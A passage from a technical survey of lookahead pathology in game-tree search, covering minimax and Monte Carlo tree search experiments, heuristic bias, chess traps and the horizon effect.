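| 5 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

With two moves, searching deeper helps in both games. With three or more, it hurts in Pearl's game but still helps in the incremental one.

Nau also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen. If there are enough moves, the player who chooses at the lowest level almost always finds one with the highest score the evaluation can give. When the search passes these scores up the tree, every option at the root gets the same value, so the program has to choose at random. The theorem assumes that any position has some chance of getting the top score, and that this chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same depth. In Pearl's game, a lost position can never get the top score,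 so the game meets only the second condition, but it still becomes pathological.

The second factor is the number of distinct scores, known as *granularity*. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, describes a version of Beal's model that uses real numbers instead of wins and losses. This version isn't pathological, even though its neighbouring positions are no more alike than those in Beal's. Luštrek attributes this to the limit on how much a single move can change a position's value. If the game is balanced now, it will still be close to balanced a few moves later, and a small error can make a slight advantage look like a slight disadvantage. Much further down, most positions are clearly won or clearly lost, and an error of the same size rarely makes one look like the other. The evaluation therefore confuses wins and losses less often the deeper the search goes, whereas Beal had assumed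 that it does so equally often at every depth.

With too few distinct scores, the advantage disappears. Each level of minimax removes some of the highest and lowest values, so after a few levels only two may be left, and the model behaves like Beal's again. In his doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, Luštrek (2007) finds that a larger branching factor speeds up this loss and that similarity between nearby positions slows it down. Wilson and colleagues report that the number of scores needed to avoid pathology grows exponentially with the branching factor if nearby positions are unrelated, but that rather few are needed if they are similar. Most chess programs use thousands of distinct scores.

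The third factor is similarity between neighbouring positions, which most researchers consider the main reason ordinary games escape pathology. Pearl doubted this. He pointed out that a player who tries can ruin almost any chess position at once, however strong it is, so neighbouring positions can't be all that similar. He thought the cause was *traps*, moves that end the game early and give the search some exact results. In his model, a game without traps avoids pathology only if the evaluation's error shrinks by more than half with each extra level of depth.

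The rook endgame has both features, since neighbouring positions are related and White can easily blunder the rook. The raw values still did not improve with depth, and Sadikov and colleagues concluded that neither feature is enough to explain the success of minimax. But their objection applies to the values, and the choice of moves did improve with depth. Luštrek's thesis also distinguishes errors in a position's value from errors in the move, and notes that either can grow with depth when the other doesn't.

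Later work tested these factors together. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues varied all three at once and found that pathology rises with the branching factor and falls with granularity and similarity. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found the same trends in simulations and then turned to real games. Their measure compares the share of correct decisions at one depth with the share at the next. Zuckerman and colleagues give the results:

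| Game | How much pathology |
|---|---|
| Two chess endgames | 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, though deeper search was better overall |
| 8-puzzle (sliding eight tiles into order on a 3×3 board) | 19.7% of positions |
| Kalah (a game of sowing and capturing seeds, modified) | Throughout the game, if the branching factor is high enough |

Nau and colleagues conclude that pathology is more common than people had thought. Zuckerman and colleagues describe Kalah as the first real game known to be pathological throughout, but the version tested, unlike the one people play, ends after a set number of moves, gives no extra turns, and lets a player "sow" from an empty pit so that every position has the same number of moves. The chess figures mean that a program could sometimes choose better by looking less far ahead, but not that it would win more games by always doing so.

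*Random Evaluations in Chess*, a 1994 study that the Chessprogramming Wiki cites, found that deeper search improves chess play even when the scores at the search frontier are random. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few, so the search tends to choose positions that give its own side more moves, which is usually an advantage in chess. If so, the optimizer's curse helps the program, because the positions with the most inflated scores also tend to be good.

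### Searching without an opponent

A planner that looks for a route or solves a puzzle takes the lowest estimated cost at every level, with no opponent whose choices would raise the values again. Bulitko and colleagues found that such searches can be pathological too, first in a small artificial tree and then in the 8-puzzle, where they used a neural network as the heuristic. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* gives an example in which the error rises from 0.461 at depth 1 to 0.486 at depth 2.

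The heuristic in that example has two properties that designers usually want. It is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost, and *consistent*, meaning roughly that its estimates for neighbouring states never differ by more than the cost of moving between them. An algorithm such as A*, which searches all the way to the goal, needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee the cheapest route. But unless an admissible heuristic is exact, it underestimates the remaining cost of some states, making them look better than they are. A planner that has to act before its search reaches the goal doesn't get the guarantee.

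This makes a *pessimistic* heuristic, one that never underestimates the cost, look attractive. If every score is an upper limit on the true cost, then so is the lowest score the search finds. The planner may overestimate the cost of the route it picks, but it can't underestimate it.

A planner with a pessimistic heuristic can still pass over the best route if the heuristic exaggerates that route's cost more than another's.

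Experiments give mixed evidence on whether pessimistic heuristics prevent pathology. Sadikov and Bratko found that they do in the 8-puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues report that such heuristics were also less prone to pathology in path-finding and in artificial trees. But Luštrek, who did the work on artificial trees, reports the opposite in his own summary. He found that it mattered most that estimates of the total cost never decreased along a path, and that an admissible heuristic also helped. *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on path-finding, likewise presents the two results as contradictory. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest in the 8-puzzle and may depend on the problem.

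Pathology can also have causes other than the heuristic's errors. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study of path-finding that found some degree of pathology in over 90% of the problems. Luštrek tested path-finding on maps from commercial computer games and found that pathology was common but not very strong. He attributes it to two features of the algorithm he used, LRTS. It updates its heuristic as it goes, and this learning worked best at small depths. It also searches again only after taking as many steps as it had looked ahead, so a shallow search replans more often. A program like this can do worse with more depth even if it doesn't steer toward states that its heuristic overrates.

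### Error-minimizing minimax

If minimax goes wrong because it treats scores as facts, one remedy is to treat them as probabilities. Nau tried this in 1983, at Pearl's suggestion. His program treated each score as the chance that a position is won and combined these chances by the rules for independent events. This removed the pathology in Pearl's game and led to clearly more correct choices than minimax, though it made almost no difference in the incremental game. When the two methods played 3,200 games against each other, the new one won only marginally more, so choosing correctly more often may not win many more games.

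Wilson and colleagues proposed a different method, *error-minimizing minimax*. For each position, the program backs up a win-or-loss label and the probability that the label is wrong. It also scores each position directly, and uses that score if it is less likely to be wrong than the result of the search below the position.

Suppose that the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time and that Player 1 has two moves:

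1. After the first move, both of Player 2's replies lead to positions that the evaluation calls wins for Player 1. The search concludes that the first move wins, but this is wrong if either label is wrong, which has a probability of 19%. The direct score agrees that the move wins and has an error of only 10%, so the program keeps the 10%.
2. After the second move, one of the replies leads to a position that the evaluation calls a loss for Player 1. The conclusion that this move loses is wrong only if that label is wrong and the label for the other reply is right, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$. This is better than the direct score's 10%, so the program keeps the search result.
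3. Player 1 therefore appears to have a win. This is wrong if the first move really loses and the second does too, which has a probability of $0.10 \times 0.91 = 9.1\%$. Without the direct scores it would be $0.19 \times 0.91 \approx 17.3\%$.

The program would play the first move anyway, so here the method only improves the estimate of how reliable the label is. It can change the choice when the direct score and the search disagree.

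Zuckerman and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 5,000 instances of Pearl's game that lasted 11 moves, using an evaluation that was randomly wrong 20% of the time. Ordinary minimax got worse with depth, while error-minimizing minimax got worse only slightly, between depths 7 and 9. At depth 7 it made over 20% more correct choices than minimax. The slight drop occurred because the program had to guess which positions were really lost, and it disappeared when the program was given this information.

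They also built games between the two extremes by taking an incremental board and refilling some squares at random. In tests to depth 5 with the random-error evaluation, the new method beat minimax on every mixture, and by 26% in pure Pearl games. With a more realistic evaluation based on the share of winning squares, it beat minimax only when the chance of refilling each square was about half or more. Wilson and colleagues found that with this kind of evaluation, an older method called the *product rule*, which also combines probabilities, did slightly better than the new method.

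In the modified Kalah, error-minimizing minimax and ordinary minimax played 10,000 random games at each depth, and error-minimizing minimax won more at every depth. Zuckerman and colleagues had found its error rate, 0.2, by trial and error. They also had both methods search equally deep, which favours error-minimizing minimax. Ordinary minimax can skip much of the tree with alpha-beta pruning, but error-minimizing minimax has to visit those positions to calculate their errors. In the same amount of time, ordinary minimax could search deeper, and in a game where depth helps, that could easily outweigh the benefit of minimizing error.

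The method also assumes that errors at different positions are independent, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge is generally untrue. In a blind spot, the direct score and the scores below it would all be wrong in the same way, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error, and the program would be far too confident in the result. Wilson and colleagues also see no obvious way to measure the error rates of natural evaluations.

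## Does Monte Carlo tree search over-value the states its heuristic favours?

MCTS averages the results of many visits, so one overrated position hardly affects the value at the root, whereas in minimax it can set that value. Averaging protects MCTS quite well against random errors. If the scores of 100 states in a branch have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average is typically off by about 0.02.

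Averaging does not reduce an error that all 100 states share. MCTS also uses the averages so far to choose which branch to explore next, so a branch that the heuristic overrates gets more visits than it should, and each of those visits may add another inflated score. How long the error lasts depends on how the search uses the heuristic.

### Five ways to use a heuristic

The simplest way to use a heuristic in Monte Carlo tree search is to score each new state with it instead of running a playout. Each state's own score counts once, when the search adds the state to the tree. Later visits add the scores of states further down the tree to its average. After $n$ visits the first score makes up only $1/n$ of the average, so an isolated mistake soon has little effect. But a mistake that recurs throughout the branch keeps distorting the average, because every new score contains it, until the visits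 reach finished games or states that the heuristic scores correctly.

A program can also cut a playout short and score the state where it stops. A few quick moves may resolve a pending capture that the heuristic would have misjudged, but they won't repair a mistake about something longer-lasting, such as a weak pawn structure. Mern and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search*, give a limit on the resulting bias for problems in which later rewards count for less. Suppose each step multiplies the value of what follows by $\gamma$, and the $k$-th of $n$ simulated runs takes $H_k$ steps before an estimate with an error of at most $\epsilon_k$ replaces the rest. The expected bias of the average is then at most

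$$\zeta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{H_k}\,\epsilon_k$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a heuristic error of 1 counts for 0.77 after 5 steps, 0.60 after 10 and 0.28 after 25. A playout that reaches the end of the task has no such error. In chess or Go only the final result counts, so $\gamma = 1$ and a longer playout helps only if the heuristic is more accurate where the playout stops.

A third option is to give a new node a starting value, as if $m$ earlier visits had already returned the heuristic score. After $n$ real visits, the heuristic's error shrinks to $m/(m+n)$ of its original size, provided that the results of those visits don't come from the same heuristic. If $m = 50$ and the score is 0.3 too high, the error is 0.15 after 50 real visits and 0.015 after 950. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) reports that Go programs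 typically let playout results override the starting value after a few dozen visits, because the available heuristics for Go were weak.

The heuristic can also act only on the choice of which move to try next. *Progressive bias* adds a term to the UCT formula that fades with visits:

$$\text{UCT}_j + \frac{H_j}{n_j + 1}$$

The extra term is $H_j/(n_j+1)$, where $H_j$ is the heuristic score of child $j$ and $n_j$ is its number of visits. With $H_j = 1$, the term falls to 0.01 after 99 visits, while UCT's own bonus is still about 0.53 if the parent has 1,000 visits and $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$. An error in $H_j$ therefore does its harm early, when it can waste visits on a bad move instead of a better one. This matters if the budget is small, but the error doesn't directly inflate the child's average value, because $H_j$ never enters that average.

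Finally, the heuristic can choose the moves in playouts that run to the end of the game. The results are then real game outcomes, but they come from games between two weak players. If the heuristic never selects a certain defence, the playouts will overrate the attack, and running more of them from the same position reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The error shrinks as the tree grows, because the tree then covers more of the moves that the heuristic gets wrong.

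Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, found something similar with random playouts in Mancala, a close relative of Kalah. Running more playouts from each new state improved UCT's play only a little, and the improvement soon levelled off. Adding more states to the tree helped much more. With a fixed total number of playouts, running just one per state worked best.

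### Why the convergence guarantee may lapse

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem implies that UCT eventually stops choosing wrong actions, but two papers appear to disagree about whether this still holds when a heuristic supplies the scores. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the playouts in a chess program with a hand-designed evaluation and wrote that this preserves convergence. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis warn that the guarantee may not hold when an estimated value replaces actual rewards.

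The difference depends on whether real results eventually outweigh the heuristic scores. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Klink and colleagues, 2019) states the main assumptions behind proofs of this kind. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each move's expected average payoff approaches a limit as visits increase. Heuristic scores can meet both conditions. The proof then shows that the search finds the move with the best limit, which may not be the move with the best true value.

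In a finite game where each state contributes its heuristic score once, the search eventually runs out of new states to score. Every later visit ends in a finished game, so the real results outweigh the heuristic scores and the estimate converges to the true value. This is the case that Ramanujan and colleagues describe. But if the program never searches below a fixed depth and rescores the states there on every visit, the heuristic scores replace real results. UCT then converges to the move that would be best if those scores decided the game, so more search does not correct the heuristic's errors at that depth.

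Even where the guarantee holds, it may be useless in practice. For a tree with $K$ moves per state and a depth of $D$, the bias of the value at the root after $n$ iterations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K D \log n}{n} + \frac{K^D}{n}$$

Dam and colleagues prove a result for a family of back-up rules, and this is the special case for the ordinary average. The second term becomes small only when $n$ is much larger than $K^D$, the number of lines of play. With Shannon's 30 moves per position and a depth of ten, $K^D$ is about $6 \times 10^{14}$. A bound like this may be far too pessimistic for a typical game.

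### How long a refuted move keeps its lead

Take a program with two moves. Move A returns 0.6 on every visit. Move B returns 0.8 for its first 100 visits, because the heuristic overrates the positions after it, and then 0.2 once the search has found the opponent's refutation. After $k$ further visits, B's average falls below A's if

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 0.2\,k}{100 + k} < 0.6, \quad\text{that is, if } k > 50$$

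For the next 50 visits to B, the program would still play a move that its own search has refuted. The delay grows in proportion to the number of misleading visits. If B had returned 0.8 for 10,000 visits, it would lose its lead only after more than 5,000 further visits. In general, if B returned $v$ for its first $n$ visits and $r$ afterwards, and A returns $a$, then B loses its lead after $n(v-a)/(a-r)$ further visits. Ramanujan and colleagues derive a formula of the same form and conclude that averaging can make recovery from poor early choices very slow.

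B's value remains inflated even after the program stops ranking it first. At 150 visits, B's average is 0.6, which is 0.4 above the value the search has since found for it. A program that plays the most-visited move may also take longer to switch to A, because A's visits must first overtake B's.

This correction doesn't happen if the search runs out of budget before it finds the refutation. Suppose finding it would take 1,000 visits to B, but the program has a budget of 800 iterations. The program then plays B and values it at 0.8. The value is too high and the move is wrong, but a budget of 200 would have led to the same move, so more search hasn't made the choice worse. More search would make it worse only if B looked worse than A at first. If B's first 50 visits returned 0.5 and the search reached the overrated positions only after those, a program with a very small budget would play A,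 one with a larger budget would play B, and one with a much larger budget would return to A.

Ramanujan and colleagues used a simulation to measure how long the search can take to recover from favouring a losing move. They built game trees with two moves per state and a depth of 20, in which the player at the root wins by going left and loses by going right. They arranged the other results so that the losing side looked better on average (0.5 against 0, on a scale from −1 to +1). They counted the iterations until the value of the root rose above 0.7 and stayed there. The first few samples sometimes happened to favour the winning move and sometimes the losing one.

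| How deep the opponent's refutation lies | Iterations if early samples favour the winning move | Iterations if early samples favour the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 36 | 148 |
| Middle | 77 | 610 |
| Deep | 560 | 3,800 |

Although the winning move's follow-up was easy to find in these runs, a bad start made the search take four to eight times as long. When both the follow-up and the refutation were deep in the tree, the search needed at least 30,000 iterations even after a good start. The paper calls UCT "overly optimistic" about such states. The misleading values came from the arrangement of wins and losses in the tree, not from a hand-designed evaluation. However, a heuristic that overrated the same branch should delay the search similarly.

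The depth of the refutation matters so much because the simulated opponent switches to another reply whenever the search finds a good answer to the current one, and the search then has to find an answer to the new reply too. In the simulations, placing the second of two critical moves ten levels deeper multiplied the time needed to find it by roughly 75. A planner without an opponent can settle on one good line and ignore the rest, so the number of critical choices matters, not their depth.

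### Averages run low and maximums run high

Averaging also pushes MCTS values down, because the average at a node includes visits to inferior moves that the search made in order to explore. This is why the root in the first worked example of MCTS had a lower average than its better move. Backing up only the value of the best move would avoid this, but it would bring back the optimizer's curse.

Both effects appear in Coulom's measurements of his Go program Crazy Stone, published in 2006 in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. He took 1,500 positions from the program's games against itself on a 9×9 board and compared the backed-up value after a given number of simulations with a reference value. The errors are in points of the final score.

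| Simulations | Mean error, average | Mean error, maximum | Typical error, average | Typical error, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | 6.44 | 41.70 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | 6.26 | 9.48 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 | +0.23 | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | 1.85 | 1.49 |

With few simulations, the maximum has a typical error (root mean squared error) of 37 points, nearly half the board. With many simulations, it becomes slightly more accurate than the average. Coulom's program used a mixture that shifts from the average to the maximum as the number of simulations grows.

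The reference value was Crazy Stone's own estimate after twice as many simulations, computed with the mixed rule, rather than the true value of the position. If the playouts misjudged a position in the same way at both simulation budgets, the table would show no error. The figures therefore describe the bias that the back-up rule adds and can't reveal a systematic error in the scores themselves.

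Averaging more or less protects a planner without an opponent from over-valuing states. In a two-player game, however, the average underestimates a position's value for whichever player moves there. At Black's nodes, this makes the position look worse for Black, and so better for White, than it is, which is why the blunder in Shannon's illustration can look best to MCTS at first. The averages at White's own nodes further down have the opposite effect, so the net error differs from move to move.

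### A grid world without overestimates

Mern and Kochenderfer looked directly for overestimates in a problem with no opponent. An agent moves around a 10×10 grid with two goals, worth 10 and 3, and two penalty squares, worth −10 and −5. Each step succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. They computed nearly optimal values for every square. UCT then searched up to 25 steps ahead and scored its leaves with these values plus uniform random noise between −0.1 and +0.1.

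One study observed no overestimation by Monte Carlo tree search at any budget it tested. It attributes this to averaging, since an action's value continues to include the poor results of early exploration. A simpler Monte Carlo method in the same study, which followed a fixed policy after the first step, is less affected by those early results.

The result supports Coulom's finding about averages but provides little evidence about whether search exploits a heuristic's errors. The noise was symmetric and at most 1% of the largest reward, so there was hardly anything to exploit. The study also counts an overestimate only if it exceeds a margin, which was 0.1 in its slot-machine test. If the grid test used the same margin, noise of at most 0.1 at the leaves could not have produced a counted overestimate by itself. A heuristic that overrated the squares around a penalty by 5 would have been a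 much harder test, and averaging might not have offset an error of that size.

Since a planner can also choose wrongly without overestimating anything, Mern and Kochenderfer give a separate bound for wrong choices.

### Shallow traps in chess

The clearest cases of inflated values in MCTS come from chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a *search trap* as a position where a player's bad move has given the opponent a forced win. The trap's *level* is the depth of the winning strategy. A minimax search that starts before the bad move always finds the trap if it looks one move deeper than the trap's level.

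They checked how often such traps lie within one move of ordinary positions, using positions from 200 grandmaster games and from 200 games in which a program played a random move a third of the time and otherwise followed GNU Chess's evaluation. After 47 plies, about 12% of the grandmaster games and up to 15% of the partly random games had a shallow trap. In Go such traps are rare until late in the game, because the result depends on territory across the whole board rather than on the fate of one piece.

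Ramanujan and colleagues next tested whether UCT detects these traps. They let it search as many nodes as minimax needs to identify the trap, and recorded the values it assigned on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1.

| Trap level | Move that UCT rated best | Move that minimax rated best | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
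| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

The true value of every move in the last column is −1. UCT overrated the level-7 trap by about half the scale, and scored it only 0.007 below its top-ranked move. It still ranked the trap last in each row, so the error did not make it choose the trap on any of these four boards. The paper warns that a program whose move values differ so little will eventually pick a losing move, particularly one that loses material instead of the game.

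To test whether UCT missed the trap only because it visited it too rarely, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search in the trap position itself, so that every iteration went there. For the level-3 trap, the estimated value quickly dropped to −1. For levels 5 and 7, it generally stayed above −0.15 even with ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, though some runs found the level-7 win after about five times as many. In the level-7 trap, the search spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than the win it was missing.

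This fits the account of averages at the opponent's nodes. The opponent needs a precise sequence of moves, and until UCT has identified it, the opponent's other replies keep the average up. But the paper presents UCT as a method that needs no hand-designed evaluation and doesn't report using one at its leaves, so the result isn't evidence that UCT exploits one. Four boards are too few to say how large the inflation usually is.

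### Chess and Mancala with hand-designed scores

In their other paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's playouts with the hand-designed evaluation from GNU Chess. Against ordinary UCT with 10,000 iterations, the modified program scored 55% with only 50 iterations, 85.5% with 100 and 96.5% with 1,000, counting a draw as half a win. More search helped over this range, despite any errors in the evaluation.

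In chess, Monte Carlo tree search with 50,000 iterations was only about as strong as a minimax search two levels deep that used the same evaluation, so the evaluation alone can't explain its weakness. Ramanujan and colleagues attributed the weakness to chess itself, where a single reply can decide the game.

They also ran the comparison without any chess knowledge, with minimax scoring each unfinished position by the result of one random playout. UCT then scored 94% against a four-level search and 96% against a six-level search with roughly equal numbers of nodes. This is about what one would expect from Coulom's table, since a single random playout is an extremely noisy score. A good evaluation has less noise to average away, so averaging mainly slows the search down.

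GNU Chess's evaluation was good but still made serious mistakes. For a position from a grandmaster game, Ramanujan and colleagues compared the evaluation's ranking of the moves without search to the ranking from an eight-level minimax search. The two rankings agreed only loosely. Moves that the evaluation rates highly and the deeper search rates very low are of most interest, because they could fool a planner. In 52% of 50 grandmaster games, a two-level and an eight-level search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move in at least one position.

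Mancala allows a cleaner comparison of the two back-up rules, because both minimax and UCT play it well. Ramanujan and Selman's heuristic subtracts the number of stones the opponent has captured from the number the player has captured, and ignores what is about to happen on the rest of the board. They played a version of UCT that averages these scores against one that backs up the maximum at the player's nodes and the minimum at the opponent's.

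The two versions were about equal at 500 iterations, and the one using maximums and minimums pulled further ahead as the budget grew. If inflated scores had been the main problem in this game, that version should have done worse, because it passes the most inflated score straight up the tree. Part of its advantage came from finished games, whose exact results it passes up just as directly. To remove most of that effect, Ramanujan and Selman had the two versions play only the first 14 plies and a strong minimax program finish the game for both sides. The advantage then disappeared or became a slight disadvantage with small budgets, but it came back with larger ones.

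These experiments measure playing strength. Neither compares the values UCT assigns under a hand-designed evaluation with true values, so they can't show how much a move's value is inflated or how often the inflation determines which move UCT chooses. The trap and grid studies both have true values, but the trap study lacks the hand-designed leaf scores and the grid study has only faint noise.

### Games in which UCT gets worse with more search

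Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT can show lookahead pathology, as minimax does in Pearl's game. They invented a family of *critical win-loss games*, in which every state is either a win or a loss for the player at the root. A losing player has only losing moves, while a winning player has one randomly chosen move that is guaranteed to keep the win. Each of the winning player's other moves loses the win with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only the guaranteed move does.

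Chess positions were searched to 20 ply with Stockfish to test whether high critical rates are realistic. In 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. Later in the game, either nearly all or almost none of the alternatives changed the result in most positions.

The heuristic scores in the experiment also came from chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan switched off Stockfish's neural network, leaving its hand-designed evaluation. They collected its scores, without any search, for about 100,000 positions from each of two kinds of play, and sorted them by whether a deep search evaluated the position as won or lost. When UCT reached a new state in an artificial game, it received a score drawn at random from those for won or lost positions.

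For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and counted how often UCT found a correct first move with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They also varied the number of moves per state and the constant $c$, which weights the exploration bonus.

| Critical rate | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Worse choices under all the settings tested |
| 0.9 | Worse choices mainly with many moves per state and strong exploration |
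| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

With a critical rate of 1, the result also held in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and with scores from an engine for the board game Othello. A program that chose well with a tree of 100 states could choose badly with one of 10,000.

A search that gets worse with a larger budget may not be following its heuristic's errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that a larger budget can make UCT worse even if every state it adds gets its true value. Their theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1 and a UCT search that explores so strongly that it fills the tree level by level.

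The reason is easiest to see when each state has two moves. The table shows how many winning states lie below the right move and below the wrong one, which follows from the rules of the game.

| Levels below the move | States on that level | Wins below the right move | Wins below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
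| 5 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| 6 | 64 | 22 | 21 |

On every level, the right move leads to exactly one more winning state than the wrong move. At the top this is the difference between 100% and 0%, but six levels down it is the difference between 34% and 33%. Since a level-by-level search has most of its states at the bottom, the two averages become almost equal as the tree grows. In a large tree, which states the search happens to have reached on an unfinished level can easily affect the averages more than the difference between the moves does. Minimax would choose correctly at any depth with the same perfect scores, so the error comes from averaging.

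The theorem requires an enormous exploration constant:

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2 \ln N}}$$

For a budget of $N = 100$, the theorem requires a value of about 330, whereas the chess experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4. The simulations produced pathology at values much lower than the theorem's, and Nguyen and Ramanujan think the bound can be tightened.

The theorem assumes a perfect evaluation, so it doesn't show that UCT exploits evaluation errors. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's simulations, pathology appeared when exploration was strong, even with true values in place of heuristic scores. With imperfect scores and a critical rate of 1, it appeared at every level of exploration they tried. The errors may have contributed when exploration was weak, although the two sets of games also differed in depth. Each state drew its score independently of its neighbours, so the errors were random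 and the games don't include the kind of mistake that a real evaluation repeats across a whole branch.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the model. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, though the games in that test were much smaller. In Mancala, UCT became stronger as it added states to its tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in any real domain.

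## What do these errors look like in chess programs?

Chess researchers have described two mistakes that a chess program's evaluation can repeat across a whole branch. In the *horizon effect*, a program plays delaying moves that push a loss past the depth of its search, so it scores the resulting positions too highly. In a *fortress*, one side is far ahead in material but cannot break through, and the program still counts the extra material as a winning advantage.

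### Quiescence search

The simplest horizon error is the one Shannon foresaw, where the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens. Programs avoid it with *quiescence search*, a second and much narrower search that begins where the main one ends. According to the lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), it follows only captures, or sometimes captures and checks, and either player may decline to capture. The value of a frontier position $s$ is then

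$$Q(s) = \begin{cases} \max\left(h(s),\ \max_{s'} Q(s')\right) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min\left(h(s),\ \min_{s'} Q(s')\right) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions that a capture can lead to. The $h(s)$ inside each bracket is the value of declining. Without it, the search would assume that players must make even bad captures. The search ends by itself because the players run out of pieces to take.

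The Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence Search* gives the example of a queen that takes a pawn on the last move of the main search, which makes the material count +1. If another pawn guards the square, Black can recapture and bring the count to −8. Black chooses the lower count, so the program scores the position at −8 and doesn't play the capture.

Quiescence search changes where the program applies its evaluation, but not the evaluation itself. It also misses any threat that begins with a quiet move, which is enough to bring back the horizon effect.

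### Pushing a loss past the horizon

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, named the horizon effect. In the abstract of *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traces it to an interaction between the evaluation and the rules for ending the search. A program can raise its score either by preventing a loss or by delaying it until after the last position it examines, and the score doesn't show which it did.

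Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example that Friedel (2020) gives in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but ...c4 attacks it there, and in Friedel's line White gets at most the c4 pawn for it. The program searches three plies and then follows captures. The table shows material in Shannon's piece values, relative to the starting position.

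| Line | Score after three plies and any captures | Material once the bishop has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | −2 | −2 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | −1 | −3 |

In the top line, quiescence search includes Black's recapture on c4, so the program scores the line as losing a bishop for a pawn. In the bottom line, White first plays 1.e5, attacking a knight with the pawn. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop on the last ply of the search. Black has no capture that wins it, and ...c4 isn't a capture, so the program scores the position as if the bishop were safe. It therefore plays 1.e5 and loses a pawn for nothing.

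On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the program searches for another delay. It finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and seems to save White's own bishop. This line scores −3, the same as letting the bishop go for a pawn. Berliner treats the bishop as a complete loss, so he expected the program to give up the rook. Black then plays ...c4 after all, and White ends up 5 points behind instead of 2.

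Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clear advantage into a hopeless position. This can happen because the program decides afresh on each move. It compares what it would lose by delaying once more with the whole threatened loss, without counting what it has already lost through earlier delays.

In another case Friedel shows, Black can win easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead blocked the attacking bishop with four pawns, one after another, and White took them all, by which point the game was a draw.

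A deeper search makes this kind of delay more expensive. Suppose each delay costs $c$ pawns and takes two plies, and the threatened loss is worth $L$. To hide the loss from a search of $d$ plies, the program has to fit about $d/2$ delays into a single line, and this looks worthwhile only if

$$\frac{c\,d}{2} < L, \quad\text{that is, if } d < \frac{2L}{c}$$

If each delay loses a pawn and a rook is at stake, the limit is about ten plies. This rough estimate fits Friedel's remark that current programs find a forced mate in the rook position within a second or two. However, a check forces a reply and may lose no material, in which case $c = 0$ and no fixed depth is sufficient. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists searching deeper after checks among the usual measures against the horizon effect. It also quotes Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called these delaying moves "an unresolved defect of chess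 programs".

An opponent who understands the effect can exploit it. In 1983 Friedel tested chess computers on a position where White can take a trapped knight but then loses to Black's pawns. Against a popular machine, the CC Sensory 9, he left the knight alone and moved his king away. The machine could have won by ignoring the knight, but it gave up two pawns to postpone the capture, and the game was drawn.

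### Gains that last until the search stops

The same gap can make a gain look real when the opponent can undo it. Berliner called this the *positive* horizon effect and thought that earlier writers had largely overlooked it. In one of his positions, the evaluation gives White credit for a knight on e5, but Black can drive the knight away at once with the pawn move ...d6. A program that searches five plies first exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and puts the knight on e5 on the fifth. The search ends before ...d6, and quiescence search doesn't consider that move because it captures nothing.

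This is a clear example of exploiting an evaluation because the exchanges only serve to place the knight on e5 when the position is scored. In the blind-spot calculation, a planner came across overrated states by chance, so how often it did depended on how rare they were. Here the program can create them by reordering its moves, so even a rare blind spot may be easy to reach.

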